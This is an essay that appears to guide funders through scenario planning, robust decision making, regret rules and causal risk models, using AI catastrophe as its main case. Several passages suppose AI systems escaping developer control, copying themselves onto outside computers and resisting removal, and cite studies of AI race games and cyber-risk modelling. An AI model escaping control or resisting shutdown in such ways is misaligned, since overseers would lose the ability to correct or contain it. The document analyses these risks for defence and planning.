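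CFG's *The future of AI* draws several policy lessons from the results, including that open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify, support innovation but require strong defences against misuse. The scenarios provide little independent support for this lesson, though it may well be correct. CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more for policy. A rule like this about two yes-or-no parameters can eliminate 128 of the 512 combinations. The scenarios can therefore illustrate what misuse might look like, but they can't be used to estimate how often openness would lead to it.

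Two other exclusions depend on debatable assumptions. CFG ruled out an arms race between America and China unless AI can already speed up AI research, although governments could start racing because they expect that it will. It also ruled out any future without an international agreement in which one developer leads all its competitors by a year while America leads China by less than a year. Those conditions contradict each other only if the leading developer is American. The rule therefore excludes a possible future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead, which American planners might especially want to examine.

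CFG chose not to assign probabilities to its scenarios, so they can't by themselves support its claim that futures without major disruption are "unlikely". CFG offers some separate support by arguing that even wide use of existing AI would change work and culture. The scenarios can establish more modest, conditional claims. In one ending of *Plateau*, the scenario with the slowest progress, hackers remove the safeguards from an open model and attack small businesses and local governments. If this sequence is credible, better cyber defences could be worth buying even if AI improves slowly.

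In *Plateau*, progress has levelled off by late 2026 because developers have run short of data and money, but the benchmark results that Todd collected show the opposite. The story correctly has coding agents becoming routine for software teams by 2026. CFG never presented *Plateau* as a forecast, so the error doesn't count against its method, but planners can use the dates in a scenario to decide when to revise or drop it.

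### Threat models and theories of victory

To judge an option within a scenario, planners also need to know how that option would change the outcome. A threat model describes how a catastrophe happens, and a theory of victory describes how people avoid one.

In one threat model, an AI system copies itself onto outside computers and disrupts power grids for several days. P could help by finding and disconnecting those computers. In another, companies and governments gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can't take them back, and there may never be a specific event that leads anyone to call P. A funder that says only that P "reduces AI risk" hasn't decided which of these dangers it is paying to address.

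Theories of victory apply equally well to other catastrophes. For R, the resilient-food pilot, the theory might be that producers expand alternative foods before stocks run out. If stocks would last six months and expansion takes two years, a successful laboratory demonstration would not be enough. R would have to speed up the expansion, or someone would have to pay for larger stocks as well as R.

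Convergence Analysis suspects that theories of victory are the more useful of the two, because it is easier to design a strategy to achieve one outcome than to avoid many. It also thinks a good theory should keep reducing risk over time. A constant 1% annual chance of catastrophe gives about a 63% chance over a century. If the annual risk started at 1% and fell by a twentieth each year, the total chance would never exceed about 18%. An intervention that only holds risk steady may still be worth funding if it allows time for a better one.

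Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years, and argue that each calls for a different strategy:

| Survival story | What it suggests doing |
|---|---|
| Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Very little |
| Humanity bans the research | Use AI accidents to build support for a ban |
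| Powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying us | Create conditions in which AI is content to coexist with people |
| People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Prevent accidents and monitor AI closely |

Cappelen and colleagues want people who dismiss AI risk to say which of these stories they believe, since each has its own difficulties. A funder can fairly ask the same of anyone proposing an intervention. P clearly belongs to the last story, because it would help to disable dangerous systems. It might do some harm in the second, because if P contains every accident quickly, politicians may never be alarmed enough to agree on a ban. Few people would let an accident spread to create that alarm, but P could preserve some of the warning by publishing what went wrong after each incident.

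### Playing out a scenario

In a simulation game, players decide how governments and companies react to one another, whereas the writer of a scenario has to guess. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

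Four teams usually play, two as governments and two as technology companies. On each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and decides how to use its AI researchers, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep some of their moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength. A dice roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

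Most games had 8 to 12 players, though five games at effective altruism conferences had 20 to 60. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

In the games, companies usually raced one another, and governments used hacking and espionage to catch up. Teams tended to form blocs along national lines. They often left negotiations until late, when agreements were hard to reach and sometimes collapsed because a team cheated. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power was the main reason for Chinese action against Taiwan. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

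That last result is striking because many of the players already knew about AI risk, but it shows how people behave under this game's rules, which encourage racing. Governments can win by accumulating power, and a team that waits near the end may have no later turn in which to benefit. The designers also built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments react too slowly is partly built into the game.

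The facilitators' judgement also affects the results. All three facilitators had helped create the game, and they wrote the paper with a colleague who led their discussions. They completed written reports on only 17 of the 43 games, so some of their evidence comes from memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also report that players from America and Europe were less comfortable portraying Chinese leaders. Their observation that "China" took AI safety at least as seriously as "America" may reflect those players' beliefs more than how either government would act.

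The 43 games had different facilitators and formats, but nobody changed one feature at random and compared the outcomes, so they weren't an experiment. A funder interested in response teams could run one by randomly assigning 40 groups to play with or without a response team. The results would show whether the team changed the players' behaviour, for instance by making companies report accidents earlier, but not how much it would reduce real AI risk, which a cost-effectiveness model needs.

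Avin (2024), one of the facilitators, considers workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools for exploring the future, provided that they are realistic and use data. They can also serve as practice. In a proposal published by Rethink Priorities, Marie Davidsen Buhl suggests simple exercises for organizations that work on AI risk, to test their leaders under pressure and build trust before a crisis. A month-long pilot of the scenario research behind such exercises would cost about $16,000 for two people. Buhl was only moderately enthusiastic, because the best candidates might do more good in other jobs and might discover little that is new.

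Her post also mentions ALERT, a plan for a team of reservists who would respond to major crises. Its backers looked for a founder in 2022, but the project never launched. Anyone considering P should find out why, though one failure doesn't show that a government team would fail too.

### Do scenarios improve judgement?

Scenario planning is best known for helping the oil company Shell cope with the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. A single success is weak evidence, because companies have little reason to publicize scenarios that didn't help. Experiments are a better test, and they support only some of planners' claims.

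In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker reported that management students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. This is usually an improvement, because people's ranges tend to be too narrow. *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (2015), by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, studied professionals judging long-term transport investments. Reading a scenario moved their opinions in the direction it implied, and after considering several they tended to favour more flexible investments. They did not become consistently less confident. Scenarios can therefore change choices, but neither study could show that the new choices worked out better.

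Scenarios can also distort judgements of probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) through an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The typical answers were 0.14% and 0.47%. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both do. But the invasion supplies a reason for the suspension, which makes the story easier to believe.

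Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes a related problem among political experts. When they considered many detailed scenarios, they raised the probability of each so much that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The more open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were more susceptible, perhaps because they could more easily imagine how each outcome might happen.

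AI scenarios are especially likely to seem more probable than they are because they are so detailed. CFG's hacking story, for example, has a group break through the model's safeguards in December 2027. Each extra step makes a story more vivid but lowers its overall probability, as each step does in Robin Hanson's argument for being frozen after death.

Planners reply that the purpose of scenarios is to test plans, and that a vivid story can expose a flaw in P whether the story has a 1% or a 20% chance of happening. If a rehearsal shows that P's staff have no legal way to disconnect a data centre, planners can fix the problem without a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares this to military planning, in which officials prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment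 at AGI companies*, similarly classify scenario analysis as a way to identify risks and leave ranking them to other techniques.

The reply is convincing when the aim is to improve P, but less so when it is to choose between P and Q. Every rehearsal takes time and money, and the scenarios recommended in the military comparison are "plausible" ones, which is already a rough judgement of probability. Planners who refuse to make that judgement openly can still make it through their choice of scenarios, as American officials did when most of their planning scenarios concerned terrorism. A funder that wants both better plans and usable probabilities could ask one group to write the scenarios and another to estimate the risks before reading those scenarios.

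## Choosing options that hold up across many futures

A funder that has worked out what P would achieve in several scenarios still needs a way to choose. If P does best in one scenario and Q in another, the obvious next step is to estimate how likely each scenario is, which planners hoped to avoid. Robust decision making postpones those estimates and tries to make the choice depend less on them. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out the method at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, for policies whose effects last for decades. They look for options that do reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

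### Trying to make a strategy fail

Analysts begin by listing the available actions, the uncertainties, the measures of success and the relationships that connect them, which they usually build into a computer model. They then:

1. propose a strategy and run it through hundreds or thousands of futures
2. search for futures in which it does badly, and work out what those futures have in common
3. revise the strategy or add a new one, and test again
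4. ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another strategy became the better choice
5. choose signposts, which are observations that would tell them to change course.

In ordinary decision analysis, experts first supply probabilities, which the analyst uses to find the best option. This method doesn't require anyone to discuss probabilities until the fourth step, when only a few of them matter.

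Lempert, Popper and Bankes tried the method on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century, using a simple model that divides the world into a rich North and a poor South. One strategy, No Increase, forced pollution per unit of output to fall as fast as the economy grew. At first it compared well with 15 alternatives. The team then ran a computer search from 500 random starting points to find futures in which it had high regret. Regret is the gap, in a given future, between a strategy's results and those of the best available strategy. In the worst future they found, cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as it had in the past, and No Increase wrecked the South's economy.

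So they revised it into Safety Valve, which kept the same target but relaxed it whenever the annual cost passed 1% of output. Safety Valve did much better when growth was fast and clean technology was slow to arrive, but they searched again and found a future in which pollution set off waves of epidemics in the South while leaders there did nothing.

Lempert and colleagues then asked how much such failures should matter. Safety Valve had high regret in 51 of 2,278 sampled futures. The best alternative for those 51 enforced looser limits whatever they cost. Safety Valve was still the better choice overall unless each of the 51 was nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, which would give the 51 a combined probability of just under a fifth. When the team allowed for a sudden advance in clean technology, Safety Valve remained the better choice, but the threshold fell to about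 five times as likely, or a combined probability of about 12%.

This was only a demonstration. RAND staff stood in for the stakeholders, and the model couldn't represent education or the differences between China and Nigeria. But a funder could use the same procedure to improve P. In the earlier grid, even a team with the power to order a shutdown achieves little when harm comes within hours. This suggests automatic cut-offs, and the funder can reach that conclusion without first estimating how often emergencies move that fast.

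### Different rules for the same table

Testing each option against each future produces a table of results, and analysts have several rules for choosing an option from such a table without using probabilities. Suppose the world will face exactly one of three futures, each option costs $100 million, and the options would save these numbers of lives, in thousands. The expected benefits assume the futures have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

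| Option | AI crisis | Engineered pandemic | Food-supply loss | Expected benefit | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (AI response team) | 80 | 30 | 10 | 58 | 80 |
| Q (protective equipment) | 5 | 90 | 20 | 32 | 75 |
| R (resilient-food pilot) | 5 | 20 | 90 | 18 | 75 |
| S (warning centre) | 35 | 40 | 35 | 36.5 | 55 |

A funder who accepts those probabilities should choose P, since 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 58.

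One who doesn't accept them could use minimax regret. For each option in each future, the analyst calculates

regret = benefit of the best option in that future − benefit of this option

and then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. P has no regret in an AI crisis, but 60 in a pandemic and 80 in a food-supply loss. S is never the best option, yet its regrets are only 45, 50 and 55, so the funder would choose S.

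Max-min is a more cautious rule that picks the option with the best worst case, which is again S. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes max-min as often too conservative, and minimax regret as less so. Max-min's choice can also depend entirely on a future in which every option does badly. Suppose we add a fourth future so bad that P saves 1 and the other options save nobody. Max-min now picks P, because a worst case of 1 beats a worst case of 0. S's regret in that future is only 1, so minimax regret still picks S.

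Satisficing favours the option that meets a set standard in the most futures. If the standard is 30, S meets it in all three futures and P in two. If it is 50, S meets it in none, while P, Q and R meet it in one each. S can therefore look like the safest option or the worst, depending on the standard the funder picks.

A no-regret option is worth its cost in every future under consideration. If the same $100 million would save 15,000 lives elsewhere in every future, S would be the only no-regret option of the four. The name is misleading, because S has a regret of at least 45 in every future. A funder with enough money for everything worthwhile can safely buy no-regret options, but if it can afford only one option, the label is no reason to prefer S to P.

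S does well by several of these rules, but no set of probabilities gives it the highest expected benefit. Suppose the funder instead put $40 million into P and $30 million each into Q and R, with benefits in proportion to spending. This split would save 35 in an AI crisis, 45 in a pandemic and 37 in a food-supply loss, which matches S in the first case and beats it in the other two. Because the split is a weighted average of P, Q and R, at least one of those three must have a higher expected benefit than S whatever the probabilities are. A funder attracted to S as a hedge should therefore consider the split first. S might still be the better hedge if P achieves nothing until it is fully funded.

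### An option nobody chooses

Suppose someone now proposes T, a vaccine programme (unrelated to the T in the scoring example). It would save 150 in an engineered pandemic and nothing in the other futures. These are the maximum regrets:

| Option | Before T | After T |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 120 |
| Q | 75 | 75 |
| R | 75 | 130 |
| S | 55 | 110 |
| T | – | 90 |

Minimax regret now favours Q, although the funder has learned nothing new about Q or S and isn't going to fund T. Including T raises the best achievable result in a pandemic from 90 to 150, which adds 60 to every other option's regret there. Q's pandemic regret was zero before, but S already had some, so the increase pushes S's maximum regret above Q's.

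A defender of the rule could fairly say that T, if it is a real proposal, shows how much a funder would miss by neglecting pandemics. But a supporter of Q could exploit the rule by proposing a T that nobody could build, much as adding an option with no chance of winning can change the winner in a scoring exercise. Expected benefit, max-min and satisficing with a fixed standard avoid this weakness because they evaluate each option independently of its rivals. Analysts who use minimax regret should at least settle which options are feasible before calculating, then check whether dropping any losing option would change the choice.

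The statistician Leonard Savage, whose formula for regret Lempert and colleagues use, listed other faults in the rule. It can give improbable disasters too much influence. In a group, one person's opinion can count as much as an opinion shared by everyone else, and members can manipulate the result by misstating how likely they think each future is. Lempert and colleagues therefore use regret mainly to search for weaknesses, and leave the final choice to people who have seen where each strategy fails.

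### Climate policy under 100 models

Researchers have used these methods most in fields such as water management and climate policy, where they have working models of the system. For example, the recent paper *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* combines five projections of population and growth, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming to produce 100 models. It finds the best emissions policy under each model, then tests all 100 policies in all 100 models.

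The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, sooner than about 80% of the candidates. Peak warming under this policy averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C, while across all combinations of policy and model it averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C. The policy with the highest average welfare, when every model counts equally, ends net emissions nearly thirty years later.

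The rule favors caution because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and fifteen times as much in the worst cases. The highest regrets come mostly from futures in which warming slows economic growth permanently, instead of reducing output one year at a time. Only one of the five damage estimates includes this permanent slowdown, so 20 of the 100 models largely determine the result. Someone who thinks that estimate is wrong has little reason to accept the 2050 date because of this rule.

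To check that the result didn't depend on worst cases, the team also looked for the candidate with the lowest average regret. It follows almost the same path until 2050. This is reassuring about the date, but it makes the explanation less clear. With equal weights,

average regret = average of the best results − average result of the policy

and the average of the best results is the same for every policy. Ranking policies by average regret must therefore give the same order as ranking them by average welfare. In the table above, for example, P has the highest average benefit with equal weights (40) and the lowest average regret (46.7), while S comes last on both. So a dislike of regret can't explain why the policy with the lowest average regret reaches zero decades before the one with the highest average welfare. A likelier reason is that the team chose the former from its 100 candidates,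 each designed for a single model, but let the latter follow any path. Some of the difference that the study attributes to regret may come from that limited menu.

In *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition*, Burton, Nijsse and Salter (2025) tested whole packages of policies for India's electricity sector. Their model was too slow to run for every case, so they trained fast statistical approximations of it to test the packages in thousands of scenarios. Packages that included a partial phase-out held up better against the main uncertainties, although long construction and connection times remained an obstacle.

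Both studies rely on models that researchers can at least partly check against past temperatures, prices or construction times. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI crisis. A computer could simulate P in 10,000 imagined crises, but the results would depend on guesses about how a response team affects each one.

### Signposts

Another limit of the climate study, which its team acknowledges, is that each policy is fixed in advance and doesn't change in response to new information. Lempert and colleagues expect most robust strategies to be adaptive, and they draw on a planning method by their RAND colleague James Dewar. The method combines actions that make a good future more likely, hedges against bad ones, and signposts that show planners when to change the mix. For example, a funder might start P with $20 million, keep $80 million in reserve, and decide beforehand to expand the team if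 an AI system copies itself onto outside computers and resists removal.

The example shows how valuable a good signpost could be. If the funder learned which future was coming before it had to spend anything, it would save 80, 90 or 90, depending on the future, for an expected benefit of 84. Funding P immediately gives 58. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay reduces the benefit by less than about 31%. A response team that needs two years to recruit staff could easily lose more than that, because the clearest sign of an AI crisis may appear only when the crisis begins.

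Some AI companies already have triggers of this kind in their safety policies, which name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will add when a model reaches them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) objects that these triggers are mostly internal and deal with one type of hazard at a time, so companies and governments don't know how the others would respond to a crisis that spreads. It proposes a public registry of scenarios, where AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act and what they would then do. Some might post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act.

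Mengesha accepts that prevention still scores higher in expected-value calculations for existential risk, and argues only that extra money may now do more good if spent on coordination. The registry is a proposal, so there is no evidence yet that it would work. Its triggers would also be hard to set. False alarms would damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while triggers that are too insensitive would let harm build up unnoticed.

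### A pilot for AI crises

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot that applies these ideas to government preparations for AI crises. They chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each class they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the harm and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three features have eight combinations, so the design calls for eight scenarios per class, or 32 in all. (The matrix the team describes has 28.)

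They then listed 65 capabilities, each a function applied to a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. A rater first asks three pass-fail questions: whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores its effectiveness and its harmful side effects on three-point scales. Decision rules turn these ratings into a ranking by counting the share of scenarios in which each capability qualifies:

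| Rule | When a capability qualifies |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It meets a need, is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | It passes the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

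Most of the rules gave similar rankings. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly all of them. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this result holds, a government could start preparing before it settles its attitude to risk.

The evidence is thin so far. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and supplied the ratings itself instead of asking a panel of experts. It says it doesn't hold strongly to the results. The agreement between rules is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use the same ratings and four of the five require only partial effectiveness. When the team required decisive effectiveness, the order changed. Containing deployed systems ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilizing institutions qualified in only 4%.

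That change matters for the choice between P and S. A warning and coordination centre would mostly help mobilize institutions and connect governments, while a response team with legal powers could contain a dangerous system. A funder who wants to help a little in many AI crises would lean towards S, and one who wants to stop a few of them would lean towards P. The rules therefore lead to different answers to the question this funder most needs to settle.

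"No-regret" also has a weaker meaning here than usual. The team describes a no-regret capability as useful in any future, but it ranks capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they qualify, so the top-ranked capability could still fail to qualify in many scenarios.

Ranking capabilities separately is also a problem when many of them are needed together. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the team judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable. If that is right, a government that bought only the top three might gain almost nothing in those scenarios. It would do better to test whole packages, as Burton and colleagues did, even though there are many more possible packages than capabilities.

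The pilot offers better support for acting early. The team judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities would usually be impossible for governments to improvise in time, and that governments would struggle most with loss of control and concentration of power. Naming a lead agency in advance costs little, and the case for it doesn't depend on comparing the scenarios' probabilities. P's $100 million is harder to justify without that comparison.

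### Counting scenarios gives them weights

Any rule that counts or averages scenarios gives each of them a weight, as with the American planners' terrorism scenarios. With one scenario for each future in the example, P has the highest average benefit, at 40. If an analyst adds a second engineered pandemic that differs only in the name of the pathogen, Q's average rises from 38.3 to 51.3 and P's falls to 37.5. Q then ranks first, even though pandemics have not become more likely.

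Minimax regret avoids this problem, because copying a future doesn't change any option's largest regret. But a single extreme scenario can change which option it favors. Suppose the analyst adds an unusual AI crisis in which P saves 200 and the other options do no better than in the ordinary AI crisis. S's maximum regret rises from 55 to 165, and P becomes the choice, with a maximum regret of 80. The new scenario would have the same effect even if its probability were one in a million.

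Mengesha and colleagues concede that without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios in the library acts as the weighting. They don't want to add probabilities, since that would bring back the predictions they are trying to avoid. Instead, they propose declaring the scenarios' features in advance and covering every combination, so that nobody can give a favoured threat extra weight by adding several versions of it unnoticed.

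This prevents careless duplication, but the library still gives implicit weights to different kinds of scenario. Filling every combination makes intended and unintended harm count equally, which is a strong assumption about how crises begin. The weights also depend on how threats are divided into classes. Loss of control and concentration of power together make up half the weight, with 16 of the 32 planned scenarios. If the team had treated them as one class with eight scenarios, their share would have been a third. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the more severe one, which biases the library towards disasters.

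Stating these choices openly lets critics change them. Someone who thinks accidents are three times as likely as deliberate attacks can reweight the existing ratings in minutes, without consulting the experts again. Replacing one of the features takes more work, because it requires new scenarios and new ratings, but it better tests whether a ranking depends on how the team divided up the possibilities. A capability that stays near the top under several sets of features has a much stronger case for government funding than one that leads only under the original set.

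Lempert and colleagues deal with weights more directly, by calculating how far they would have to move before the decision changed. Their calculation for Safety Valve treats all the futures within each group as equally likely, so it doesn't escape the objection entirely, but it reduces thousands of unknown probabilities to one ratio. The same approach works for P and Q. If the chance of a food-supply loss stays at 10%, P has the highest expected benefit when the chance of an AI crisis is above about 41%, and Q does when it is below that. A funder who started with 60% could be too high by nearly 20 percentage points and still be right to choose P, but one whose experts are split between 30% and 50% would need better evidence about that probability.

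## Causal models that join scenarios to probabilities

The 41% threshold in the last example depends on how many lives P and Q would save in each future, and those figures were invented. A real funder could ask a panel to guess them directly. With a causal model, analysts instead describe how a harm comes about, event by event, then estimate how likely each event is with and without the intervention.

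Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that risk modeling needs both scenarios, to give a full picture of the risk, and estimates, to weigh costs against benefits.

### One blackout, traced backwards and forwards

The standard tools come from nuclear and aerospace engineering. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, trace them to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure this way. A fault tree starts from the event people want to avoid and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Here is a small invented one:

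- A national blackout lasts more than a week. This requires *all* of the following:
  - An attacker gets into the grid's control systems, by *any* of these routes:
    - criminals break in with the help of AI
    - an AI system that has escaped its developer's control breaks in
    - an insider opens the way.
  - Nobody disconnects the affected systems in time.
  - Operators can't restart the grid by hand.

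Engineers call "all" an AND gate and "any" an OR gate. There are three ways to reach the blackout, one for each route in, and all of them require both the failure to disconnect and the failure to restart. Those two failures are shared bottlenecks. P, the AI response team, would work on disconnection, so it could help no matter who the attacker was, while research on keeping AI systems under control would close only one route. We can see this before entering any probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues list finding bottlenecks as one of the benefits of building a model.

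The bottleneck depends on the diagram being accurate, though. If an attacker could destroy transformers within seconds, for example, disconnection would no longer lie on every path. A bottleneck can also be expensive to widen or narrow, so a funder who finds one has a candidate for funding, but not necessarily the best one.

Probabilities help with that. At an AND gate we multiply them, and at an OR gate with independent causes we calculate the chance that at least one occurs. Suppose the three routes have yearly probabilities of 2%, 1% and 1%, disconnection fails 40% of the time and a manual restart fails 20% of the time. Then

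chance of blackout = [1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99)] × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.3% a year

Research that completely closed the AI route would lower this by about a quarter. P would do the same by cutting the failure rate for disconnection from 40% to 30%. P's proportional effect would stay the same even if all three route probabilities were badly wrong, as long as its success didn't depend on the route. Analysts can therefore take the "proportional reduction" in the basic cost-effectiveness formula from the tree even when nobody knows the absolute risk.

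An event tree runs the other way, from an initiating event through the successes and failures that follow. Suppose the initiating event is the break-in, somebody notices it in time in 80% of cases, and disconnection then works in 75% of those. The 40% failure rate is split equally between break-ins that nobody notices in time (20%) and those that people notice but where disconnection fails (20%). A perfect response team could only halve the failure rate, because it can't respond to an attack nobody has seen. Money for S, the warning centre, might do more once P was working well.

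### When the steps fail together

Multiplying 0.4 by 0.2 assumes that a failure to disconnect doesn't change the probability that the restart will fail. A very capable attacker would make both failures more likely. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence. Its arrows connect uncertain events, and each event has a table of its probabilities given the events that point to it.

Suppose half of all attackers are strong. Disconnection fails 70% of the time against strong attackers and 10% against weak ones, while a restart fails 35% of the time against strong attackers and 5% against weak ones. The average failure rates are still 40% and 20%, but the chance that both fail is now (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.35) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05), or 12.5%, instead of the 8% we get by treating the failures as independent. If disconnection has just failed, the attacker is probably strong, and the network raises the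 chance that the restart fails from 20% to about 31%.

This realism requires many estimates. An event with ten yes-or-no causes can need a table with 1,024 rows. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, compared with 45 for a model with ten parameters. Most current AI risk models assume independence, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at hiding it.

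Standard Bayesian networks can't contain feedback loops either. Causal mapping, which Koessler and Schuett describe, is looser and may suit these loops better. A group draws events and the links between them, then looks for central events, clusters and loops. Such a map of P might include a loop that a fault tree for a single blackout would miss, in which quick rescues encourage companies to deploy riskier systems, which cause more emergencies.

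### Early maps of AI catastrophe

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) combined fault trees with influence diagrams, which are networks that also include decisions. It used them to show how an AI much more intelligent than people could cause a catastrophe and which interventions might prevent it.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (Clarke et al., 2022) maps the wider debate about AI risk, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map runs from analogies and general beliefs about AI, through possible routes to human-level systems and the speed of later progress, to the ways people might lose control. It also covers how different kinds of safety research could change the outcome. The software can take probabilities, but the project's main achievement was to put scattered arguments into one structure, where people who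 disagree can look for where their disagreement starts.

An arrow on this map means that learning about one thing should change our estimate of another, though the first doesn't always cause the second. That is fine for forecasting, but a funder needs to know what causes what. For example, companies that publish safety reports might have fewer accidents because careful companies are more likely to publish, in which case paying careless ones to publish would achieve little. Anyone using such a map to choose interventions has to check which arrows would still hold if somebody deliberately changed the event each one starts from.

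### Bands instead of exact probabilities

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that accepts rough answers to try to cover a wide range of dangers from a given AI system. Assessors examine the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, access to the world, and the parts of society it could affect. For each feature, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. They trace pathways forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, which gives them two chances to notice a missing step.

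They then place each pathway in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The severity bands are defined by deaths, economic damage, environmental damage and other criteria. The likelihood bands run from above 1 in 10 to below 1 in a trillion. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

This is still a risk matrix, with the faults that Cox identified, but its scales extend much further than those of the British register, so it includes a cell for an event with a one-in-a-million chance of killing most of humanity. The bands also discourage people from pretending to know whether a probability is 0.3% or 0.4%.

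The summary is less suited to judging interventions. For each group of features, the report card shows the highest risk level that any scenario received. If ten scenarios are at level 7 and an intervention eliminates nine of them, the level remains 7. A funder should therefore look at the accompanying tally of scenarios, which would show the improvement. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the method keeps the highest well-justified estimate. This rule is sensible for deciding whether to release an AI system, because underestimating the danger could be disastrous. But it would distort a comparison between P and Q if the pandemic team averaged its estimates and the AI team kept its highest.

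### From hacking tests to annual damage

SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, goes further towards exact quantities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break the harm from cyberattacks into four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They break down the chance of success further using fault-tree fragments inside a Bayesian network. They first estimate each factor for attackers with little or no help from AI. Then they ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve a particular task from a standard test of hacking ability, but nothing harder. Repeating the question for harder tasks gives a curve that connects test scores to damage. A simulation combines the answers and carries their uncertainty into the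 result.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports results for nine types of attack. In seven, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above its level without AI, and systems that could solve every task in the tests raised it much more. No single factor explained the increase across the nine. Because the four factors multiply, damage would grow about fivefold if AI raised each of them by half. A defence that targeted only the chance of success would leave the other three increases in place.

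Murray and colleagues advise against using these exact figures for decisions. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models. The team used AI models as stand-in experts to produce estimates at larger scale, and a human expert checked their output for implausible values. Where the team compared the two, the AI estimators predicted less total risk than the human experts did, and the gap grew as the tasks got harder.

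The team also tested a human reviewer of its starting estimates by falsifying three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This was a clever check that he was reading carefully and could spot large errors, but it covered only one person and didn't establish whether the other nine probabilities were right.

The more serious weakness for catastrophic risk is that the method, according to Murray and colleagues, probably underestimates total harm when a few events do most of the damage. They recommend modeling such events separately. Suppose an ordinary attack costs $1 million and one attack in 10,000 costs $100 billion. The rare attacks add $10 million to the average cost per attack, ten times the cost of an ordinary one. An expert who pictured only ordinary attacks would miss most of the expected harm, which is the harm P is meant to prevent.

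### Scenario writers and underwriters

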